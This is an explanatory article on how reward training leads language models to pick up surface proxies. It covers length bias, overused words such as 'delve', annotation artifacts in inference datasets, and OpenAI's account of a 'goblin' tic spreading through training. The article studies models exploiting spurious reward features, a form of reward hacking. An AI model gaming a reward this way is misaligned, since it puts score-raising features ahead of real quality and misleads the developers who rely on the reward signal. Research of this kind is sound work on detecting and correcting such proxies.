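# Surface proxies learned by AI models and how they are detected

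## Surface proxies and how reward training produces them

A surface proxy is a feature of a language model's response, such as its length or a recurring word, that earns reward in training without being the quality the reward is meant to measure. Proxies arise because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers instead collect judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a scoring model to those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Any feature that tends to accompany the preferred answers, such as bold text, a confident tone, praise for the user or a high word count, can therefore raise the score.

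The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it within a longer series of training stages and describes the preference stage as mostly about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. The training is therefore partly meant to teach some surface features. For example, numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so a reward that favours them in recipes is working as intended.

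*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a feature is spurious or relevant. A feature is spurious if, for a given prompt and with every other measured attribute of the response held fixed, the expected true quality stays the same whatever value the feature takes. If the expected quality changes, the feature is relevant. The result applies only to a given collection of prompts and responses, since numbered steps that help in a recipe may do nothing for a letter of condolence. The test also depends on true quality, which nobody observes directly, so in practice researchers substitute the judgment of a person or another model.

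Length falls between the two categories. Singhal, Xu and colleagues allowed in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, because longer answers are often more thorough. But longer answers also tend to contain more hedging, flattery and padding. The two-way test of Lamparth and colleagues would usually class length as a relevant feature, because some of it does bear on quality, and they accept that this makes their count of proxies conservative. It seems more useful to treat length as a proxy to the extent that extra words earn more reward than the extra content deserves, for example when a paragraph that repeats the introduction raises the reward as much as one that supplies a missing step.

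### From preference pairs to a reward model

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one was preferred. Singhal and colleagues used three datasets that determined this preference in different ways. One contained 19,600 comparisons by human raters. Another contained 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more upvotes as preferred. In the third, a language model wrote the rejected answers under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

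A reward model turns such records into a numerical score for any single response. As Lambert describes the usual design, developers take a language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the last token and outputs one number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

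P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. This penalty is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3.

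This loss contains no term for the reason behind a choice. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pairs in which one answer is better. In 900 of them the better answer is also longer, and it is chosen every time. In the other 100 the better answer is shorter, and it is chosen 60 times. A scorer based only on length predicts 900 + 40 = 940 choices correctly, or 94%. One based only on quality predicts 900 + 60 = 960, or 96%. A useful reward model therefore beats a word counter by only 20 predictions in 1,000. On a test set of 100 similar pairs, with ten in which length and quality disagree, the word counter would match or beat the quality scorer more than a third of the time by chance.

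A model that can use both features will generally do so. Suppose the better answer instead wins 891 of the 900 easy pairs, and we fit a Bradley-Terry model with one weight for "better" and one for "longer". In the easy pairs the better answer is also longer, so the two weights must sum to log(891/9), about 4.6. In the remaining 100 the better answer is shorter, so the quality weight minus the length weight must be log(60/40), about 0.4. The solution gives quality a weight of 2.5 and length a weight of 2.1. The raters may have liked long answers, or those 100 pairs may have been close calls that anyone would judge inconsistently. The fit gives length a positive weight in either case, and ten times as many pairs of the same kind would only estimate the same two weights more precisely. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data,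 whatever the sample size, and that among these functions a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

### Shortcuts in earlier text classifiers

A reward model is in effect a text classifier whose input is a pair of answers, and researchers had found classifiers relying on surface cues well before RLHF became common. The best-studied case is natural language inference. Given one sentence, the premise, a model has to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). For two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

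Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done little better than guessing, but it got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it got 54% and 52%, compared with 35%. When asked for a false sentence, the workers who wrote the hypotheses often negated something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. For a neutral sentence they often added a purpose, as their guidelines did in an example about a dog that runs "to catch a stick". Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral. The problem was how these features were distributed across the labels, not errors in individual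 examples. Deleting examples to fix it can create a new proxy. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

Models that were given the premise also relied on the same cues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Part of this gap may exist because some examples are hard for other reasons. The model had also learned much of the task, since 72.7% is still far above chance.

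In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models follow a simple rule, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They counted 2,158 cases in MultiNLI's training set that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could get them right with a second shortcut and keep the first. The researchers then generated 30,000 test examples from templates, half of which break the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". Four models that scored well on the ordinary test set mostly fell below 10% accuracy on the rule-breaking half, where guessing gives 50%. BERT, then among the strongest language models, got 0% on examples that swap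 subject and object. Adding examples of the missing kinds to the training set reduced the failures, which suggests that the original training data caused much of the problem.

Counterexamples are also scarce for negation. In a MultiNLI training split described in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of 206,175 examples (0.7%) combine a negation word with the label "entailment". Getting all of them wrong would barely raise a model's average loss.

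*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brings such cases together with similar ones from image recognition and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network sorts by position, so it does no better than chance once the positions change. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fit the original pictures, so a test set drawn from the same source can't show which one the network learned. The same limitation applies to the 94% and 96% scorers above.

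These cues have persisted across several generations of models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

### From a reward model to a policy

A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes on whatever unusual inputs it happens to receive. In reward training, by contrast, the reward model scores text from the policy, the language model being trained, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise that score. A shortcut in the reward model therefore changes the mix of text that the reward model has to score.

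Developers usually limit how far the policy can move from its starting model. The training objective is the average reward of the policy's responses minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. To compute the divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, then average over the policy's own responses. The result is zero when the policy hasn't changed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

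This objective has an exact solution. Write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving response y to some prompt, and p(y) for the trained policy's. The best policy is

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula back: the objective for any policy then equals β log Z minus β times that policy's divergence from p. A divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when it is zero. For two responses A and B the Z cancels, and training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

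Now take a feature that occurs in 1% of the starting model's responses and earns 1.0 extra reward, other rewards being equal. With β at 0.5 its odds rise by a factor of e squared, about 7.4. They go from 1 in 99 to 7.4 in 99, and the feature now turns up in about 7% of responses. The outcome depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of responses after training |
|---|---|---|
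| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can still produce different policies.

Together, the two formulas show that a small preference among raters can greatly change how often a model uses a phrase. Under Bradley-Terry, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a rater prefers A, so the optimal policy raises those preference odds to the power 1/β. Suppose raters favour responses with some phrase 55 times in 100, all else being equal, and the reward model learns this exactly. With β at 0.04, the standard setting that Singhal and colleagues used, a phrase that began in 1% of responses would end up in about 60% of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces a systematic shift in raters' choices through the same steps, from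 the choice probabilities to the fitted reward differences to the odds of each response. Actual runs need not reach the optimum, and according to the same paper, the realised change depends on the model's capacity, the optimisation procedure and how reward varies across responses.

### Data, reward model and policy

A proxy can appear in the preference data, the reward model, or the policy. In the preference data, it is an association between a feature and a response being chosen. A reward model has the proxy if it scores responses higher for having the feature, and a policy has it if the reward causes it to produce the feature more often or in more extreme form. Finding the proxy in one of these places does not show that it is in the others.

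An association between a surface pattern and a label in training data does not show that a model trained on that data uses the pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether text classifiers use such patterns, such as the word "never" in MultiNLI, which is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. A language model proposed surface patterns, and the researchers kept those with a statistically solid link to a label. They then edited each pattern out of example texts while preserving the meaning, to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten patterns, nine affected BERT but only six affected RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data. RoBERTa was unaffected by contradiction cues that BERT relied on. In sentiment classification, the procedure found no pattern that the model exploited.

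A reward model can also err in the opposite direction, by turning a weak association in the data into a strong preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the training data of widely used reward models and concluded that standard pipelines magnify subtle artifacts. For example, Singhal and colleagues found reward models whose scores closely followed answer length, although their training data was only slightly biased towards longer answers.

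The formula for the optimal policy already shows several reasons why a reward model's bias may not become a habit in the policy. Training multiplies starting probabilities, so a feature that the starting model uses once in a million responses will appear only about seven times in a million after its odds rise sevenfold. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a bonus given equally to every answer to a prompt cancels out, so this training cannot turn a uniform bonus for medical answers over cooking answers into a habit. The formula also predicts a rise in a feature only if other rewards are equal, which is a large assumption. A pet phrase that adds 1.0 to the reward gains nothing overall if it tends to occur in answers that lose 1.0 for being vague.

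A reward model may favor a surface proxy even if the policy trained on it shows no sign of one. Training from a different starting model or with a smaller β may produce a policy that exploits the proxy, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can rule this out.

A habit in the policy does not prove that the reward model favours that habit. The starting model may already have had it, which can be checked by comparing outputs from before and after training. The habit may also be a by-product of something else the reward favours. If the reward favours long answers, for example, the number of exclamation marks will rise because longer answers have more room for them. Some policies have no separate reward model to examine. In direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, developers train the policy directly on the preference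 pairs. The reward is then only implicit, and equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the starting model's. Anyone with access to both probabilities can calculate this reward, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. Someone who has only the outputs cannot.

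## Counts of words and phrases in model outputs

Someone who has only a model's outputs cannot calculate its reward but can count words, usually as occurrences per million words. A count means little on its own, so researchers compare a model's text with human text, an earlier version's output, the same model's output before preference training, or its output under a different setting. The comparison they choose limits what they can conclude. Any stage of training could explain why ChatGPT uses a word more often than scientists do, but if a model uses the word more after preference training than before, the cause probably lies in the later stages.

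Researchers commonly use a chi-square test to rule out chance as the explanation for a difference in word counts between two texts. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if both texts used the word at the same rate. It treats occurrences as independent, but in real text they cluster (an article about radar will use the word "radar" many times), so the test overstates the evidence that the rates differ.

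### "Delve" and other words in scientific abstracts

In early 2024, scientists on social media pointed out that "delve" and a few other words had become strangely common in research papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, developed a repeatable way to identify such words. They compared mostly biomedical abstracts in the PubMed database from 2020, when few people used language models, with those from 2024. About 7,300 words had increased by a statistically significant amount. Many, such as "omicron", had an obvious reason to increase. They therefore worked down from the largest percentage increase, removed words that scientific advances or world events could explain, and stopped once they had kept 50. Some of the 50 still had no clear link to AI. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

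They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. The resulting 9,953 AI abstracts covered the same research as the human ones, so subject matter could not explain much of the difference in vocabulary. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 rising words significantly more than the human authors had. In PubMed, "delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million, and "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19. The percentage increase was far larger for "delves", although "underscores" gained almost three times as many occurrences per million.

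Juzek and Ward tested two possible explanations for why ChatGPT favours these words and found support for neither. One is that the words are common in its training text. OpenAI has not published that text, so they looked at likely parts of it, including Wikipedia, news and arXiv abstracts, and found the words far less often there than in ChatGPT's abstracts. The other is that the words come from the English of the people who rate answers for AI companies, many of whom live in countries such as Nigeria. They found no sign of this in a collection of regional varieties of English, although it had only about a million words for most varieties.

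The researchers also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with the same architecture. The Base version had only learned to predict text, while the Chat version had also gone through fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured each model's per-word entropy on the human and AI abstracts as an index of how hard the text was to predict. Base scored 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on the AI ones. Chat scored 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's prose was distinctly easier for it to predict than human prose. This points to the later stages of training, but ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in much more than the 21 words, and any of those differences could have produced the gap.

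Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like the words. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts written with and without them, and analysed 607 ratings. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT, and had no clear preference for the other pairs. The researchers acknowledged that the materials were flawed, because ChatGPT had to work words like "surpasses" into abstracts where they didn't fit, which made the writing worse.

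### The same model before and after preference training

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) searched for overused words by comparing two versions of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one from before training on human preferences (Base) and one from after it (Instruct). This training used direct preference optimisation. They gave each model the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had it write the rest. A third model then removed stray comments and repetition, leaving 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. Software then labelled each word's part of speech and grouped its forms, so that "delve" and "delves" counted as one word.

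This procedure needs no list of suspects, because it compares every word. A selection from the top 20 shows both its strength and its main weakness:

| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
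| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% |

The largest percentages are also the least stable. Base used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, which is roughly one occurrence in about two million words. One more occurrence would have cut the increase by about half. Instruct used the word around a hundred times, so the direction of the change is clear, but the exact order of the list is unreliable.

"Radar" is a false hit because several of the source abstracts discussed radar, and Instruct repeated the word in its continuations while Base did not. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, looks like another false hit. Counting the abstracts in which a word appears, instead of its total occurrences, would probably remove most such false hits.

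Other checks supported the list. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts. Later training had therefore raised the model's use of these words above the human rate, rather than only correcting for words that Base used too rarely. The list also included 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had described as typical of AI writing.

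However, the comparison covers more than preference training, because between Base and Instruct Meta also taught the model to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these steps is known to cause overuse of words, but that doesn't rule them out as causes. Comparing the model immediately before and after the preference stage would isolate the effect of preference training.

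### Do raters prefer the words?

Llama's preference stage has no separate reward model that a researcher could examine, so Juzek and Ward went back to the raters. They gave each word a score based on its rise from Base to Instruct:

score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_I(w) − f_B(w)) / f_B(w),

where f_B and f_I are its frequencies per million in the two sets of text. A text's score is the sum over its words. "Of", which rose by 2%, adds 0.002, "revolutionize" adds 1.16, and a single "nuanced" adds 8.3.

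This time the researchers did not force words into the text. Instruct wrote 500 short abstracts from keywords for each of 50 papers. The researchers discarded abstracts outside the range of 90 to 110 words or containing any of 21 notorious words such as "delve". For each paper they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, at almost identical lengths.

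The researchers recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After exclusions, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time, significantly more often than chance (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

That test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, and Juzek and Ward report that it was also highly significant. But the reported statistic compares 52.4% with zero, when it should compare it with 50%. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The experiment makes a small preference for these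 words likely but doesn't establish it.

Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters treat certain academic words as a sign of quality, because spotting a word takes less time than judging the content. However, they removed participants who read too fast or failed attention checks. This is normal practice, but it may have hidden part of the effect by removing the people most likely to judge this way.

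Under the formula for the optimal policy, even a preference of 52.4 to 47.6 multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of response by about 11 when β is 0.04, and by about 2.6 when β is 0.1. The abstracts differ in several words at once, so these factors are only a rough guide to any one word, but both are well below the roughly 80-fold rise in "nuanced". Either the raters whose judgements were used to train Llama liked such words more than these participants did, or something else contributed.

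The result for "nuanced" itself was the opposite. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% for the remaining pairs. People may have learned to recognise the word as a mark of AI writing, as with "delve" a year earlier. If so, an experiment with raters can miss the preference that led models to use a word often, because that frequent use has since changed what raters like. The two abstracts in a pair may also have differed in sentence structure or tone. Ruling this out would require pairs edited to differ in only one feature.

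### OpenAI's goblins

Unlike outside researchers, a developer can examine the rewards as well as the outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one verbal habit to the reward that encouraged it. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The models mostly used the words in metaphors.

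OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. They were also less clear-cut than a comparison of two models on the same prompts, because the mix of requests in real traffic changes from month to month. But the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the count down by setting.

ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, each with its own standing instructions to the model. The instructions for "Nerdy" were to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 27 times the average for all ChatGPT responses and about 78 times the rate for responses without Nerdy.

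OpenAI argued that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. The concentration could still have had several causes. OpenAI accepted that the instructions, which asked for playfulness, explained part of the habit. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. However, the habit had grown from one release to the next, which led OpenAI to suspect its training.

To test the suspicion, OpenAI examined outputs that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared the rewards for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs for the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a request for tax advice, and may earn higher or lower rewards for unrelated reasons. The reward designed to encourage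 the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI does not report the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely by chance. The percentage does not measure the size of the difference, which OpenAI also does not report.

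The audit also does not show whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or the playful answers they appeared in. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the goblins themselves may not have raised the score. OpenAI's account of the feedback loop fits this reading, since it begins with a reward for playful style and adds that some of the rewarded examples happened to contain the tic. The habit would grow in either case, but the distinction matters for the repair, because a reward for whimsy that no longer favours goblins can still favour another whimsical word.

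### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was working under the Nerdy instructions, but the model also began to mention goblins more often without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training in both conditions to see whether the Nerdy training had caused the wider increase. As the rate rose with the instructions, it rose by nearly the same proportion without them. This is compatible with the heavy concentration of mentions in Nerdy responses. If the rates began at 78 and 1 per 10,000 responses and both tripled, they would end at 234 and 3, and the ratio would still be 78. OpenAI concluded that the wider habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training.

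Reusing model outputs made the habit worse. OpenAI used text that its models had generated during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Once some of those answers contained goblins, the next model learned the habit by imitation, regardless of the reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which OpenAI could not have learned from a count alone.

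OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed the habit at once in Codex, where OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

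The instruction changed the model's output but not its training. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin rule, for users who want the model to mention the creatures again. Anyone who counted mentions of goblins in ordinary Codex sessions could therefore have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.5 had lost the habit.

### From a difference in reward to a change in frequency

OpenAI looked for the responsible reward only after the references to goblins had become obvious. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make this kind of explanation systematic. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's trait more or less common. Its main concern is misaligned behaviour, where arguments about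 what training will encourage have been mostly qualitative. The researchers tested the framework on a range of training pipelines and models.

A simpler calculation, separate from that framework, shows how a difference in reward becomes a change in frequency. Take the formula for the optimal policy and write λ for 1/β, so that λ = 0 gives the starting model and a larger λ means stronger optimisation. For a given prompt, let q be the share of responses that contain the word, R₁ the average reward of those responses, and R₀ the average reward of the others. Then

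dq/dλ = q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀).

As λ grows, each response's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the response's reward minus the average reward R. Summing these rates over the responses that contain the word gives q(R₁ − R). Since R = qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀, the difference R₁ − R equals (1 − q)(R₁ − R₀), so the sum is q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀).

The last factor is the difference that OpenAI measured, the gap in reward between outputs with and without the word on the same task. This gap includes any reward for features that usually accompany the word, so "goblin" could become more common even if the reward favoured only playfulness. Because of the factor q(1 − q), the same gap affects rare and common words very differently. With a gap of 1.0, a word in 1% of responses gains at a rate of 0.0099 per unit of λ, and a word in half of them at 0.25, about 25 times as fast. The share of datasets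 with a positive gap, such as OpenAI's 76.2%, leaves out both the size of each gap and how common the word already was, so a few datasets where "goblin" was common could matter more than all the rest.

The Nerdy reward did not apply to prompts without the Nerdy instructions. If no other reward favoured goblins there, the gap was zero and the formula predicts no change, but OpenAI saw a rise of nearly the same proportion as with the instructions. The formula fails because it treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Examining rewards alone would not have revealed this spread, so OpenAI had to count the word in outputs both with and without the instructions.

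### Rare habits and habits that nobody counts

Measuring how often a model uses a rare word takes many responses. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a task in which a book review contains "goblin" with a probability of 0.00011, or about once in 9,000 responses. At that rate, a researcher needs about 27,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once. Suppose an old model used "goblin" at this rate and a new one used it 175% more often. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need about 87,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant change. For a rise of 52%, like that of "gremlin", the number is about 660,000. ChatGPT easily produces that many responses, but an outside researcher who collected 1,000 from each model would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no use of "goblin" in either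 set.

Splitting the data by setting can help a good deal, because a habit that is rare overall may be common in one setting. The Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at 78 times the rate of other responses, so a far smaller sample of them would have revealed the habit. But someone has to choose the right split, and OpenAI first counted the word only because one researcher had noticed it and asked for a count.

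Comparing every word, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama, means that researchers don't have to happen to notice an overused word first, but it can produce many false positives. If a researcher tests 20,000 words at the usual 5% threshold and no word's frequency has really changed, about 1,000 will still appear to have changed. A stricter threshold removes most of these false positives, but more text is then needed to detect a real change. Counting single words also misses constructions such as "It's not about X, it's about Y", which Juzek and Ward mention as a possible confound in their own experiment. A researcher can search for that construction once somebody has described it, but an overconfident tone or a tendency to agree with the user has no fixed wording to search for.

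OpenAI's comparison of scores also worked only because the policy had already written "goblin" in some of its training outputs. Counting phrases in outputs cannot reveal that a reward model overvalues a phrase the policy has never produced.

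## Correlations in preference data and reward scores

Preference data often contain responses that a given policy would never write, because developers collect responses from many models and sometimes from people. Each response is labeled as chosen or rejected, and a reward model can also score it. Researchers can therefore look for features that correlate with being chosen or scoring highly, without editing the responses.

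### Length in early reward training

Researchers have studied length more than any other feature, partly because anyone can measure it. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward in RLHF with a formula that depends only on length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|.

The reward is 1 when a response has the target length L, which is 120 to 250 tokens depending on the dataset, and falls as the response gets shorter or longer. Simulated raters built on OpenAI's models then compared the trained policy's outputs with the starting model's on 500 prompts.

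| | Human raters | Stack Exchange | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length formula reproduced almost all of the improvement. The simulated raters may have favored long answers, but this would explain only part of the result. Singhal and colleagues also took the longest of eight outputs from the starting model. On the human-rated dataset, these outputs averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy, yet their win rate was 48%. Training for length had evidently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged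 repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

They also sorted outputs into 20-token bands and compared the average reward before and after ordinary training within each band. On the human-rated dataset, only 2% of the gain in reward remained within bands, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. For the synthetic pairs, 27% of the gain remained, and for Stack Exchange, 53%. The 2% figure is rough because outputs from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A run with a stronger KL penalty gave 15%.

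The human-rated data had the weakest preference for long answers, but the reward model trained on it gave scores that correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length gap. On the human-rated data, this reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance. On the synthetic pairs, the reward model's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly as before (0.62), even though length no longer predicted the winner in its training data. It may have learned another feature that tends to make answers longer, such as the number of suggestions.

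### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The correlation between reward and length depends on which responses one compares. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of two questions:

| Question | Words | Reward | Reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 20 | 1 | 0.71 |
| | 40 | 2 | 1.42 |
| | 60 | 1 | 0.12 |
| How does a mortgage work? | 220 | 4 | 0.79 |
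| | 240 | 5 | 1.49 |
| | 260 | 4 | 0.20 |

The pooled correlation between word count and reward, calculated across all six answers, is 0.94. The within-prompt correlation, calculated separately for each question and then averaged, is zero because the shortest and longest answers to each question earn the same reward. The pooled correlation is high only because the mortgage question needs longer answers and its answers also happen to earn higher rewards.

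Subtracting a straight line fitted to the six points, an obvious way to remove a length bias, creates a preference for short answers here, even though the reward model had no preference about length. The line rises by 0.0146 per word, and the last column gives the scores after subtraction. The subtraction brings the pooled correlation to zero but changes the within-prompt correlation from zero to −0.45.

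The within-prompt figure matters more for training, because a bonus shared by every response to a prompt cancels out. It also matters more for best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

In May 2026 Lamparth and colleagues found the same problem in a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models. For each prompt a small Llama model wrote 64 responses, and the researchers fitted the correction on one set of prompts and tested it on others. Some prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, and some from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval the pooled correlation with length, averaged over the five models without regard to sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The within-prompt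 correlations behaved very differently:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

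Only DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, clearly improved on both sets. On AlpacaEval three models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The average absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. The GSM8K correlations all ended up positive, perhaps because hard problems lead to long, wrong solutions with low rewards. Reward would then fall with length in the pooled data, and subtracting that trend would add a bonus for length within each problem.

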